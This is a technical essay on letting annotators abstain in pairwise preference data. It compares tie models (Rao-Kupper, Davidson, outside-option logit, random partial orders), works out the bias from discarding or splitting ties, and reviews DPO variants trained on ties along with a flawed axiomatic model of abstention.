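### Whether forced choice loses information

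A developer might argue that an abstain button is unnecessary because the people who would press it are indifferent between the two responses. If they had to choose, they would pick each response half the time. That even split would give the correct utility difference, zero, so forcing a choice would lose no information.

The first premise does not account for the other four reasons for abstaining. An annotator who rejects both responses because of the hot water may pick b every time she has to choose, and those choices would not show that she found b unacceptable.

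The second premise can fail even for people who are indifferent, because the definition of indifference doesn't require equal odds. Balakrishnan, Ok and Ortoleva (2021) point out in *Inferential Choice Theory* that an indifferent person has to break the tie and may choose one of the options only 30% of the time. Randomising positions cancels out a habit of choosing the response on the left, but not a habit of choosing the shorter one. If indifferent annotators choose the shorter response 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model estimates a utility gap of 0.85 where there is none.

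An even split can also hide information that matters for a decision. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, imagines three neighbours who vote on whether to plant trees or build a playground. One prefers the trees and the other two are indifferent. If the indifferent neighbours each toss a fair coin, there is a one-in-four chance that both vote for the playground and it wins even though nobody prefers it.

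More votes would reduce sampling error, but they would not reveal how many people are indifferent. The vote is 60% to 40% if 20% of annotators prefer response a and the other 80% are indifferent and split evenly, but also if 60% prefer a and 40% prefer b. A language model that always writes response a would give 40% of the second population the response they like less, but nobody in the first.

Forced choice has an advantage when the difference between two responses is too small to notice. Someone who has to guess may still pick the better response slightly more than half the time, as a strong utility model predicts. If she picks it 55% of the time, about 400 independent answers would reveal the difference, whereas the direct comparison would reveal nothing if she abstained each time.

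The objection from incomplete preferences is that forced choices can create contradictions. An annotator who cannot compare the short and long responses may pick a over b once and b over a⁺ another time. Together with her genuine preference for a⁺ over a, these answers form a cycle, although her preferences contain none. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa raised this problem in 1957, remarking that intransitivities often occur when a person "forces choices between inherently incomparable alternatives". *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) quotes this remark and cites three experiments in which people chose more consistently when they could decline to choose. The objection predicts this result, but the result is weak evidence for incomparability, because people with complete but noisy preferences would also look more consistent if they could skip the hardest pairs.

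### An experiment with a fee for deferring

Dohmen and Gerasimou's paper, now titled *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis*, reports an experiment in which 308 people in the UK and Germany chose between lotteries with prizes of up to 24 pounds or euros. Each person saw 15 menus, nine of them pairs, five times each, for a total of 75 decisions. On any menu, participants could answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the researchers drew one of the 75 decisions at random and played out the chosen lottery for money. Participants who had deferred that decision had to make it then and pay a fee of 50 pence or cents. Waiting gave them no new information about the lotteries.

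This design narrows down what a deferral can mean. Rejection is unlikely, since no lottery could lose money and deferring only postponed the choice. Participants who were indifferent or noticed no difference would have done best to pick either lottery and avoid the fee. That leaves incomparability and saving effort as the likelier explanations. But the fee was a weak deterrent, because each deferral carried only a 1 in 75 chance of having to pay it, which cost participants an average of two thirds of a penny or cent.

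Participants deferred 486 of 23,100 decisions, about 2%. They rarely deferred when one lottery clearly dominated the other. For one such pair, they deferred 13 of 1,540 decisions. They deferred 59 times on a harder pair, in which both lotteries were worth 12 on average. One lottery gave a 45% chance of 20 and a 30% chance of 10, and the other gave a 35% chance of 24 and a 40% chance of 9.

Participants deferred by far the most, 192 times, on a pair that halved all these chances of winning. They had to weigh probabilities such as 22.5% and 17.5% to win an average of 6. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, halving the chances in both lotteries does not change how they compare. If participants' preferences satisfied the axiom and they deferred only when they could not compare the lotteries, they should have deferred about equally often on the two pairs. They deferred three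 times as often on the halved pair, which suggests that many wanted to avoid awkward arithmetic for a smaller stake. Dohmen and Gerasimou also suggest that both difficulty and effort played a part.

Twenty participants deferred on the last pair all five times, accounting for 100 of its 192 deferrals. The share of participants who deferred at least once in a round of 15 menus stayed at 15% to 16% throughout, while the share whose answers in a round fitted a strict ranking rose from 34% in the first round to 57.5% in the last. The economist Amartya Sen calls incompleteness tentative if more thought or information could settle the ranking, and assertive if the person holds that the options cannot be ranked. Dohmen and Gerasimou see the steady rate of deferral as possible evidence of assertive incompleteness, but a person who finds the arithmetic tedious would probably keep deferring too.

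The response times fit a mixture of the two reasons. In the first round, participants took about as long to defer (21.6 seconds on average) as to choose (20.6 seconds), so they do not seem to have deferred just to skip the comparison. By the last round, they took 5.6 seconds to defer and 8.2 to choose, apparently because they had learned which menus they found hard and stopped working on them. The same person may therefore defer at first because she cannot decide, and later because she remembers finding the menu hard.

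The experiment also tested whether indifference can explain why people reverse their choices. For each participant, Dohmen and Gerasimou combined the five answers to each menu and treated every lottery the participant had chosen from it as equally acceptable. For 80 participants, a single ranking could then fit all of each participant's 75 decisions, though 46 of these participants needed a ranking with ties. For the other 228, about three quarters of the sample, no ranking fitted all the answers, even with ties.

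Participants who chose different lotteries from the same pair in the first and last rounds were then asked which one they now preferred. Nobody told them which they had chosen first. They named the later choice in 71% of cases and the earlier one in 25.5%, and said they did not know in the remaining 3.5%. Indifferent people would have no reason to favour their later choice, so many of these reversals probably reflect preferences that formed during the experiment.

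### Inferring indifference from repeated choices

Combining answers in this way counts a lottery as acceptable even if the participant chose it once by mistake. Davidson and Marschak had warned that explaining every inconsistency by indifference would probably make indifference "all-pervasive". Under a stricter rule from Balakrishnan and colleagues, an option counts as a genuine choice from a menu only if its choice probability is at least λ times that of the most frequently chosen option. The analyst sets λ between 0 and 1, using higher values where mistakes are likely. For a pair, the required probability is λ/(1 + λ). If both options reach it, both count as genuine choices, and a person with complete preferences is then indifferent between them.

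The observed frequencies are estimates, so the method excludes an option only if a binomial test at the 5% level rejects the hypothesis that the true probability of choosing it is high enough. The table shows how often a person must choose an option from a pair for it to count.

| λ | Required probability | Out of 6 | Out of 20 | Out of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 11 |
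| 0.7 | 0.41 | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 6 | 19 |

With six answers, a single reversal is enough to classify a person as indifferent, whatever the value of λ. An annotator who picks a six times out of ten and b four times would also count as indifferent. If her true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the test would need about 80 answers, 40% of them for b, to exclude b at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5 she would count as indifferent however many answers she gave, because 0.4 is above the required 0.33. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the same answers would indicate a preference for a.

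Balakrishnan and colleagues applied the method to the 26 people who chose between Tversky's gambles in the original experiment and its repetition. With λ = 0, where every option chosen at least once counts, the inferred choices of 15 people satisfied the weak axiom of revealed preference, a standard test of whether a ranking with ties can explain someone's choices. With λ = 1, only eight people's did. Indifference therefore explains fewer people's choices than random utility, which fitted nearly all of them but is also more permissive.

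The frequencies also do not show why both options are in the set. A person may choose each response often enough to count as indifferent because they cannot compare the two, skip the comparison, or randomise on purpose. Balakrishnan and colleagues stress that wanting a mixture is different from finding both options equally choosable. Repeating the question with a slightly improved response would help test for incomparability, and offering a bonus for careful answers would help test for lack of effort.

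Gerasimou instead lets people report indifference directly. In his experiment, 138 participants chose from menus of gift-card bundles, each worth £20, and could select as many bundles as they liked. One menu later determined which bundle they received. Participants who had selected everything on it received one of its bundles at random. The others chose again, and lost some of their cash payment if they picked a bundle they had not selected before. With two bundles on offer, an indifferent person loses nothing by selecting both, while a person with a preference risks getting the one they like less.

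Participants selected both bundles in 16% of pairs. For 100 of the 138 participants, a ranking with or without ties explained at least 35 of their 50 choices, and for 83% of these people the best-fitting rankings included at least one tie. These rates may understate indifference, because an indifferent person loses nothing by selecting just one bundle. They may also include some incomparability, because participants who could not rank two bundles had no separate way to say so and might have selected both to leave the decision to chance.

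## Probability models with a third answer

A form with a "no choice" button gives three shares for each pair of responses: p(a,b), p(b,a) and the share of abstentions. To estimate the utility gap from these shares, a developer needs a model of how abstention depends on the utilities. Most developers skip this step and either delete the abstentions or count each one as half a vote for each response. Whether this distorts the estimated gap depends on which model of abstention is true.

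### A threshold on the perceived gap

The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in 1967. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, recount their reasoning, which was that some judges cannot perceive small differences. The judge perceives the utility gap z plus logistic noise. She picks a if the perceived gap is above a threshold α, picks b if it is below -α, and abstains in between. With θ = exp(α), this gives

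p(a,b) = 1/(1 + θ exp(-z)) and p(b,a) = 1/(1 + θ exp(z)).

When θ = 1 there is no threshold, and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Subtracting both probabilities from 1 leaves an abstention probability of

(θ² - 1) p(a,b) p(b,a).

The probability of the third answer depends only on the difference in utility between the two responses. It peaks at (θ - 1)/(θ + 1) when the responses are equally good, which is one third for θ = 2, and falls symmetrically as the difference grows in either direction.

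### Ties that preserve the odds

The Rao-Kupper model breaks Luce's rule that the odds of choosing a over b equal the ratio of the two strengths, exp(u(a)) and exp(u(b)). In 1970 Roger Davidson (not the Davidson of the Stanford wagers) proposed a model that keeps the rule. He required the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two choice probabilities, so a, b and the tie have the weights

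exp(u(a)), exp(u(b)) and ν exp((u(a) + u(b))/2), with ν ≥ 0.

Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities. In terms of the gap,

p(a,b) = exp(z/2) / (exp(z/2) + exp(-z/2) + ν),

and the abstention probability has ν in the numerator instead. Abstention again peaks at a gap of zero, where it equals ν/(2 + ν), or one third for ν = 1. But it falls much more slowly than in the Rao-Kupper model, because for large gaps it shrinks in proportion to exp(-z/2) rather than exp(-z).

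### An outside option

If "no choice" means rejecting both responses, abstention should become rarer when both improve. The logit with an outside option has this property. It applies the logistic formula to a, b and the outside option o:

p(a,b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)) + exp(u(o))).

*Random Consideration and Choice* (Horan, 2018) calls this the non-standard Luce model. The probability of abstaining has exp(u(o)) in its numerator, so improving either response always lowers it. In the other two models, improving the worse response raises the probability of abstaining until the two responses are equally good.

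The table gives the percentage of abstentions at different gaps, with θ = 2 and ν = 1. For the outside option, the level is the average utility of a and b minus u(o).

| Model | Gap 0 | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 33 | 27 | 15 | 3 |
| Davidson | 33 | 31 | 24 | 12 |
| Outside option, level 1 | 16 | 14 | 11 | 5 |
| Outside option, level -1 | 58 | 55 | 47 | 27 |

The last two rows have the same shape as the Davidson row because the outside-option logit becomes the Davidson model when u(o) always equals the average of u(a) and u(b), plus ln ν. An annotator in the Davidson model therefore holds two poor responses to a lower standard than two good ones, whereas the standard in the outside-option logit stays fixed.

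Data on a single pair cannot determine which model is right. In the earlier example, six people chose a, four chose b and two declined. Both models fit these shares exactly, the Davidson model with a gap of 0.41 and ν = 0.41, and the Rao-Kupper model with a gap of 0.35 and θ = 1.41.

Repeated labels on several pairs can distinguish the models. Across pairs, the abstention probability is proportional to p(a,b) p(b,a) under Rao-Kupper and to the square root of that product under Davidson. With an outside option, the odds of abstaining against choosing a do not depend on the other response in the pair.

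### Orders that leave a pair unranked

Incomparability does not fit easily into a formula based on utilities. A more general model draws an order at random, for each person on each occasion, from the semiorders or partial orders on the options. A partial order is transitive but may leave pairs unranked, and semiorders are the special case with a fixed threshold. The person abstains when the order leaves a and b unranked.

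On one pair, this model can produce any three shares, so abstention need not follow the gap or the level at all. Several pairs together do restrict it. Every order that ranks a above b and b above c must also rank a above c, and therefore

p(a,c) ≥ p(a,b) + p(b,c) - 1.

If p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both 0.7, people must choose a over c at least 40% of the time.

The Rao-Kupper model is a special case in which each utility has independent Gumbel noise added to it, and the person prefers one option to another when its noisy utility is higher by more than ln θ. Each draw of the noise yields a semiorder. The difference of two Gumbel variables is logistic, so the pairwise probabilities are Rao and Kupper's.

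*Stochastic Evolution of Rationality* (Falmagne and Doignon, 1997) describes how a distribution over such orders might arise. Its example is a voter in an election campaign. She begins with the empty relation, which ranks no candidate above another. At random times she encounters a token, a small piece of information such as a poster or a neighbour's remark. A positive token conveys that x is preferable to y, and a negative token that x is not preferable to y.

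A positive token adds the pair "x above y" to her relation, and a negative token removes it, but only if the result is still an order of the permitted kind. Otherwise she ignores the token. Suppose she ranks x above y and nothing else, and then hears that w is preferable to z. If her relation must be a semiorder, she ignores this. A threshold representation would put x well above y and w well above z, so the higher of x and w would also be well above the lower item in the other pair. She would have to add that second pair at the same time, but one token can add only one pair. If any partial order is permitted, she adds "w above z".

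The process never gets stuck, because one can turn any semiorder into any other by adding or removing one pair at a time without leaving the semiorders. The same holds for partial orders. In the long run, each order R has a fixed probability. Let t(x,y) be the probability that a token is the positive one for x over y, and n(x,y) the probability that it is the corresponding negative one. If S is the order R with "x above y" added, the long-run probabilities balance the moves in both directions:

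Pr(R) t(x,y) = Pr(S) n(x,y).

The probability of an order R is proportional to the product of t(x,y)/n(x,y) over all the pairs (x,y) it ranks, so ranking one more pair multiplies the probability by that pair's ratio.

Falmagne and Doignon often simplify by assuming that the tokens "x is preferable to y" and "y is not preferable to x" are equally common. With only two options, the model then coincides with Davidson's for ν = 1, with a gap of 2 ln(t(a,b)/t(b,a)). If tokens for a are twice as common as tokens for b, people choose a with probability 4/7, choose b with probability 1/7 and abstain with probability 2/7. They reach these shares gradually, with everyone abstaining at the start, half after one token and 36% after two.

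Without that assumption, abstention can vary independently. When negative tokens about both options become more common, both ratios fall and more people stay at the empty relation. Falmagne and Doignon compare this to negative campaigning, which would leave many voters uncommitted.

Adding a third option can also change how often people abstain between a and b. If all tokens are equally common, people abstain one third of the time when a and b are the only options. With three options there are 19 equally likely semiorders, and seven of them leave a and b unranked, so the rate rises to 37%. None of the three formulas above allows the rate to change when an option is added.

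The theory also predicts how often people change their answers between two sessions. Falmagne and Doignon describe a test in which 2,000 hypothetical voters rate three candidates twice, 77 days apart, but did not run it. They concede that assuming one stream of tokens for everybody is unrealistic, since voters read different newspapers and have different neighbours.

### Discarding the abstentions

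A developer who deletes the abstentions and fits the Bradley-Terry model estimates the utility gap as ln(p(a,b)/p(b,a)). In the Davidson model and the outside-option logit, p(a,b)/p(b,a) equals exp(u(a))/exp(u(b)), so the estimate equals the true gap, u(a) − u(b). The developer does lose some data and all information about the abstentions.

Under Rao-Kupper the estimate is

ln[(1 + θ exp(z)) / (1 + θ exp(-z))].

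With z = 1 and θ = 2, people choose a with probability 0.576 and b with probability 0.155. The ratio is 3.71, which gives an estimated gap of 1.31 instead of 1. Without a threshold, the probabilities would be 0.731 and 0.269. The threshold removes about a fifth of the votes for a but more than two fifths of the votes for b, so the remaining votes are more lopsided.

When θ = 2, the deletion inflates very small gaps by a third and adds up to ln 2, about 0.69, to very large ones. The distorted gaps also don't add up. Two consecutive gaps of 1 appear as 1.31 each, or 2.62 together, while the single gap of 2 appears as 2.52. No set of Bradley-Terry rewards fits all three pairs exactly, but a developer would hardly notice the mismatch.

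Training then magnifies the error. With β = 0.1, a gap of 1.31 instead of 1 multiplies the best policy's odds of choosing a over b by 22.

Deleting abstentions can distort the data much more under random partial orders. Suppose a third of annotators rank only a above b, another third only b above c, and the rest only c above a. Each annotator holds a consistent order and abstains on the other two pairs. After the developer deletes the abstentions, the remaining votes are unanimous for a over b, b over c, and c over a. This cycle violates the triangle inequality, so no distribution over rankings can produce it.

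### Counting a tie as half a win

Instead of deleting abstentions, a developer may give half of each to either response. Forced choice has the same effect if people who would have abstained toss a fair coin. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, calculate the cost when the Rao-Kupper model is true. The estimated gap is

z + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²) exp(-z)) / (1 + θ² + 2θ exp(-z))].

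The added term always pulls the estimate toward zero. With z = 1 and θ = 2, the estimate is 0.90. The error is at most ln((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5.

The Davidson model has no such ceiling. With z = 1 and ν = 1, the three probabilities are 0.506 for a, 0.186 for b and 0.307 for a tie. Splitting the ties gives a 66.0% of the votes and b 34.0%, so the estimated gap is ln(0.660/0.340), or about 0.66. In general, the estimate is

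ln[(exp(z/2) + ν/2) / (exp(-z/2) + ν/2)].

For large gaps, this grows half as fast as z, because ties outnumber votes for the worse response and half of the ties are counted as votes for it. When ν = 2, it equals exactly z/2 for every gap.

With an outside option, the result also depends on the quality of the responses. The table uses the same parameters as before and shows the gap that a developer would estimate.

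| Model | True gap 1, discarded | True gap 1, split | True gap 4, discarded | True gap 4, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | 1.31 | 0.90 | 4.67 | 3.78 |
| Davidson | 1.00 | 0.66 | 4.00 | 2.52 |
| Outside option, level 1 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 4.00 | 3.17 |
| Outside option, level -1 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 4.00 | 1.77 |

Splitting therefore causes less error than discarding if people abstain because of a threshold, but discarding is better if their ties follow Davidson's model or if they reject both responses. A developer who splits rejections will also underestimate differences between poor responses more than differences between good ones.

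### When nobody recorded the abstentions

Many datasets record what people chose but not how often they chose nothing. Horan asks what one can still learn from such data. In the outside-option logit, one can recover the utilities of all the real options from these choices, up to a shared constant, but can learn nothing about the utility of the outside option.

Other models let us infer more from the choices. In one proposed by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti, a person has a fixed ranking but notices each option x only with probability γ(x), independently of the others. She picks the best option she notices and chooses nothing if she notices none. Horan proves that even when the data omit the cases where she chose nothing, her choices from menus of two and three options determine the ranking and every γ(x), and therefore how often she chose nothing.

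To see how, suppose she prefers a to b and b to c, and notices each with probability 1/2. When only a and c are available, she picks a with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/4, so the odds of a against c are 2 to 1. Adding b doesn't change the probability that she picks a, because she picks b only when she has missed a. But it lowers the probability that she picks c to 1/8, which raises the odds to 4 to 1. The old odds divided by the new odds are 1/2, which equals 1 - γ(b). The odds within pairs then give γ(a) and γ(c).

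The odds from pairs alone are not enough to identify a person's ranking. In this example the odds are 2 to 1 for a over b, for b over c and for a over c. A person who ranks c first, a second and b third produces the same odds if she notices a and b with probability 1/2 and c with probability 1/5. So c could be her favourite or her least favourite. A question with all three options would separate the two cases, because she would choose a, b and c in the ratio 4:2:1 if c is her least favourite and 2:1:1 if c is her favourite. Recording abstentions on pairs would also separate them, since she would choose nothing between a and c 25% of the time if c is her least favourite and 40% of the time if c is her favourite.

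Horan also proves that discarding abstentions preserves random utility when each randomly drawn ranking includes the outside option. To see why, suppose we draw a ranking and list the options above the outside option, in order. We then keep drawing rankings, each time adding any new options that rank above the outside option to the end of the list, until the list is complete. On every menu, the first available option on this list is the one the person would have chosen in the first draw in which she chose anything. The completed lists therefore form a distribution over rankings that matches the choices left after abstentions are discarded. The theorem does not apply to the unanimous cycle above because the annotators' abstentions do not come from an outside option included in each ranking.

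The reverse does not hold. In an example that Horan takes from Richard Brady and John Rehbeck, adding c to a menu of a and b raises the probability of choosing a from 1/3 to 7/20, which is impossible under random utility. When the no-choice cases are removed, the share of a falls from 2/5 to 7/19, and some distribution over rankings fits all the remaining choices. A dataset without abstentions can make people look more consistent with random utility than they are.

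### Training language models on ties

DPO normally uses only pairs with a clear winner. Chen and colleagues replaced its Bradley-Terry formula with the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models. Let z now be the utility gap that DPO derives from the language model's own probabilities. The losses, up to constants, are

| | Win for a | Tie |
|---|---|---|
| Rao-Kupper | -ln σ(z - ln θ) | -ln σ(z - ln θ) - ln σ(-z - ln θ) |
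| Davidson | ln(exp(z/2) + exp(-z/2) + ν) - z/2 | ln(exp(z/2) + exp(-z/2) + ν) |

A win increases the gap, and a tie pulls it toward zero. Chen and colleagues assumed that equally good responses tie half the time, which means θ = 3 and, in the notation used here, ν = 2. With these values, the pull from a tie at a gap of 1 is 0.37 under Rao-Kupper and 0.12 under Davidson. Under ordinary DPO with the tie entered in random order, the average pull is 0.23.

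They had no ties declared by people, so they constructed their own. For translation into English from Chinese and French, a language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and the automatic metric BLEURT scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO and then treated the pair with the smallest gap for each post as tied. This gave about 14,000 ties, or 15.3% of the pairs.

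Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly higher-scoring response as the winner, made the translations and summaries worse. With ties included, the two new losses performed about as well as ordinary DPO on clear pairs alone, and they kept the language model closer to the reference model. That closeness fits the theory, in which the best policy keeps the reference model's odds between two responses when the gap between them is zero.

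The models differed more in how they classified new pairs. The table gives the percentage of held-out Chinese-English translation pairs that each model classified correctly, with β = 0.1 and the Rao-Kupper rule for deciding between a win and a tie.

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1 | 33.1 | 60.1 |
| DPO, with ties | 72.0 | 62.1 | 67.0 |
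| Rao-Kupper loss, with ties | 74.5 | 71.7 | 73.1 |

Ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs was overconfident about ties. Its gaps on tied pairs averaged 0.7 but had a standard deviation of 13.2, so it usually predicted with near certainty that one response would win. With the Rao-Kupper loss, the standard deviation was 1.3. However, the researchers built the training and test ties by the same rule, so part of the improvement may come from learning to recognise near-equal BLEURT scores. The results support modelling small gaps explicitly, but they do not show how to treat two responses that a person cannot compare.

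Liu and colleagues also trained with the Rao-Kupper loss, using ties that two language models had identified among more than 160,000 pairs with human preference labels. Llama 3 identified 847 ties and Qwen2 identified 3,553. Compared with ordinary DPO, the new loss did better as the share of ties in the training set rose, and best when the set contained only ties. That last result may only show that leaving the model untrained is better than training it on nearly arbitrary winners. DPO usually starts from the reference model, where every gap is zero, and a tie produces no gradient under the new loss when the gap is zero, so training only on ties would leave the model unchanged.

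They also tried to correct forced-choice labels by assuming a value of θ and undoing the shrinkage that splitting ties causes. On a model with 160 million parameters, the correction raised accuracy on held-out labels from 53.3% to 60.4% with θ = 5. With a larger model, two language-model judges preferred the corrected version in 55.8% and 53.7% of decided comparisons. These gains are modest, and the correction assumes that ties would have followed Rao and Kupper's model and that annotators who had to choose picked either option with equal probability.

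Later papers differ on whether to treat ties as noise or as useful data. In a stress test, *PLC-DPO* (2026) corrupts the training data by replacing 5% to 30% of pairs with equally scored pairs in random order. *Beyond Pairs* (2026) arranges several responses to a prompt in a graph and puts tied and incomparable responses in the same group. Pairs within a group add no training signal, so an abstention on such a pair is in effect discarded.

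In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) instead added ties to correct a bias. If the safer of two responses usually contains more emojis, DPO may teach a language model to favour emojis. The researchers paired a safe response with a copy of itself without emojis, in random order, and trained the model on these pairs with ordinary DPO. A tie has a stronger effect on training when the model wrongly scores the two responses further apart, so they used the ties with the largest gaps in score.

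The researchers tested a small Llama model on data where emojis went with the less safe response. With 500 ties chosen this way, the model picked the safe response 68.4% of the time, compared with 59.3% for 500 ties chosen at random. On a similar task with hotel recommendations, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%. The method relies on pairs that the researchers built to be equal in quality. An annotator's abstention doesn't guarantee that two responses are equal. If she abstained because she could not compare them, a large gap in the model's scores is not necessarily a mistake to correct.

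## An axiomatic model of abstention for preference training

The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models each start from a formula. For forced choice, Debreu instead started from conditions on choice probabilities and derived a utility from them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to do the same for preference training with abstention in a paper first titled *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization*. They presented the final version, *DPO Unchained*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

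They build on the theory of Doignon and Falmagne (1974), as simplified in the textbook *Foundations of Measurement* by David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky, and add lotteries in the manner of Machina. The result they want is a utility u and a strictly increasing function F with

p(a,b) = F(u(a) - u(b)) and F(z) + F(-z) ≤ 1.

The probability of abstaining is 1 minus the sum. But the model's conditions are so strong that they rule out abstention.

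### Lotteries in place of missing responses

Debreu's theorem relies on solvability, which requires an option for every intermediate choice probability. A few responses to a prompt cannot meet this requirement. Zhou and colleagues consider solvability hard to justify for preference training, and they create the missing options by mixing the existing ones.

Choose a number q between 0 and 1, and write L(a,b) for the lottery that gives a with probability q and b otherwise. Zhou and colleagues call choice probabilities expandable if they extend to lotteries by simple averaging:

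p(L(a,b), c) = q p(a,c) + (1 - q) p(b,c),

and in the same way when the lottery is the second option. Suppose people choose a over c with probability 0.8 and b over c with probability 0.5, and the proof needs an option that they choose over c with probability 0.6. The right lottery has q = (0.6 - 0.5)/(0.8 - 0.5) = 1/3, because a third of 0.8 plus two thirds of 0.5 is 0.6.

The averaging formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability if a random device first draws a or b and the annotator then compares only the drawn response with c. Developers already draw the pairs they show to annotators, so this reading requires no new kind of question.

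Zhou and colleagues also allow for annotators who see the lottery itself, which they say requires one more assumption, that people treat a lottery over lotteries like a simple lottery with the same overall odds. That assumption does not imply the averaging formula. Take an annotator who values a lottery at its expected utility and otherwise follows the Bradley-Terry model. She chooses a over c with probability 0.9, which means a utility gap of ln 9, and finds b and c equally good. An even lottery between a and b is then better than c by half of ln 9, which is ln 3, so she chooses it with probability 0.75, whereas the averaging formula predicts 0.7.

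Unlike the mixtures in Machina's theory, these lotteries are only a device for the proof, and nobody has to like them.

### The local conditions

Call two options comparable if the person never abstains between them, so that p(x,y) + p(y,x) = 1. Say that she favours x over y if p(x,y) is at least 1/2. If she abstains often, she may favour neither. Zhou and colleagues require three things of all the lotteries with a given q, and they require them for every q strictly between 0 and 1:

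- Every option is comparable with itself.
- If x is comparable with both y and z, and the person favours x over both of them or both of them over x, then y and z are comparable.
- If she favours x over y, there is a chain of options from x to y in which each is comparable with the next and favoured over it.

Single responses fall under these conditions too, because the lottery L(a,a) always gives a.

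Zhou and colleagues call the first condition bearability. An annotator who is asked to compare a response with an identical copy is not allowed to press "no choice", and since the two are identical, p(a,a) must be 1/2. Real annotators would probably press "no choice" more often for identical responses than for any other pair.

For the second condition, suppose an annotator always chooses a correct and polite answer over one with a factual mistake, and also over one that is correct but rude. She must then never abstain when comparing the mistaken answer with the rude one, although the condition does not specify which she favours. Zhou and colleagues argue that whatever lets her make the first two choices should also let her make the third.

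That argument fails in the standard case of incomparability. The annotator described earlier judges by brevity and thoroughness, and abstains between a response that scores 8 and 3 and one that scores 2 and 9. If a third response scores 9 on both, she always chooses it over either of the others, so under the condition she cannot abstain between those two. The same problem arises whenever two incomparable responses have a common superior, and a developer can usually find one by improving a response in every respect.

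The third condition allows abstention between responses that are far apart only if smaller steps connect them. An annotator might choose a very short answer over a very long one 60% of the time, choose the long one 20% of the time, and abstain otherwise. The condition then requires a chain of answers or lotteries from the short answer to the long one such that she never abstains when comparing one with the next.

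### Monotonicity

The last condition makes utility gaps add up, much as Debreu's quadruple condition does. It involves six options. Any two of x, y and z are comparable. In the other group, x′ is comparable with y′, and y′ with z′, but nothing is yet known about x′ and z′. If

p(x,y) ≥ p(x′,y′) and p(y,z) ≥ p(y′,z′),

then x′ and z′ must be comparable too, and p(x,z) ≥ p(x′,z′).

For example, suppose that p(x,y) is 0.70, p(y,z) is 0.65 and p(x,z) is 0.80. If p(x′,y′) is 0.65 and p(y′,z′) is 0.60, the person never abstains between x′ and z′, and she chooses x′ at most 80% of the time. Each step from x′ to z′ is smaller than the corresponding step from x to z, so the total gap cannot be larger.

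In this example, if she can choose between x and z without abstaining, she can also choose between two options that are closer together in utility. This is the reverse of the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, in which people abstain most when the options have equal utility.

Zhou and colleagues require monotonicity for only one value of q, and regard it as a lighter demand than the local conditions.

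### The proof

The appendix proves the representation in two steps, first showing that the conditions on lotteries also hold for single responses. For instance, monotonicity for six responses follows from applying the lottery condition to L(a,a), L(b,b) and so on, six lotteries with the same choice probabilities as the responses.

It then uses lotteries to replace solvability, as in the example with q = 1/3. With solvability in place, a theorem from *Foundations of Measurement* supplies a utility for which

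p(a,b) ≤ p(c,d) exactly when u(a) - u(b) ≤ u(c) - u(d).

If we plot each choice probability against its utility gap, the points therefore rise from left to right, and F can be any increasing curve through them. The probabilities p(a,b) and p(b,a) sum to at most 1, so F(z) + F(-z) ≤ 1.

The second step has a gap. The lottery that solves for a given probability has a value of q that depends on that probability. Monotonicity applies only among lotteries that share one value of q, so it doesn't cover most of the lotteries in the proof. The textbook theorem needs all its conditions to hold on the same set of options, but neither the single responses nor the lotteries with one fixed q provide a solution for every intermediate probability.

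### Comparing a lottery with itself

A more serious problem appears when we apply the first condition to a lottery. Zhou and colleagues do not make the following calculation, but it uses only that condition and the averaging formula.

Let L be the lottery L(a,b), and compare it with a second copy of itself. Averaging over both copies gives

p(L,L) = q² p(a,a) + q(1 - q) [p(a,b) + p(b,a)] + (1 - q)² p(b,b).

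By the first condition p(L,L), p(a,a) and p(b,b) are all 1/2. Since q² + (1 - q)² equals 1 - 2q(1 - q), the equation becomes

1/2 = 1/2 - q(1 - q) + q(1 - q) [p(a,b) + p(b,a)].

Therefore p(a,b) + p(b,a) = 1. Because a and b can be any two responses, nobody ever abstains.

The reason is that the two copies of the lottery often produce different responses. In the earlier example, six of twelve people chose a, four chose b and two abstained. When a person compares two even lotteries over a and b, the draws differ half the time, and she abstains in a sixth of those cases. She therefore abstains between the lottery and its copy with probability 1/12, which violates the first condition.

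The result is consistent with a lemma in the appendix, which states that two lotteries are comparable if and only if each response in the first is comparable with each response in the second. If both lotteries are L(a,b), then a must be comparable with b. Zhou and colleagues use the lemma to transfer the conditions from lotteries to responses, but do not apply it to two copies of the same lottery.

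The averaging formula treats the draws for the two copies as independent, and the proof of the lemma depends on that. If the same coin toss decided both copies, the annotator would always see two identical responses and never have to compare a with b.

### What remains is nearly a straight line

Without abstention, the averaging formula is more restrictive than Debreu's theory, although Zhou and colleagues describe the conditions as reducing to that theory, with the Bradley-Terry model as a special case.

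Suppose people choose a over b with probability 0.6 and b over c with probability 0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they choose a over c with probability 0.692. They then choose an even lottery between a and c over b with probability 0.5, the average of 0.6 and 0.4. In a strong utility model, this means the lottery and b have the same utility, so people must choose each over c with the same probability. But they choose b over c with probability 0.6 and the lottery over c with probability (0.692 + 0.5)/2 = 0.596.

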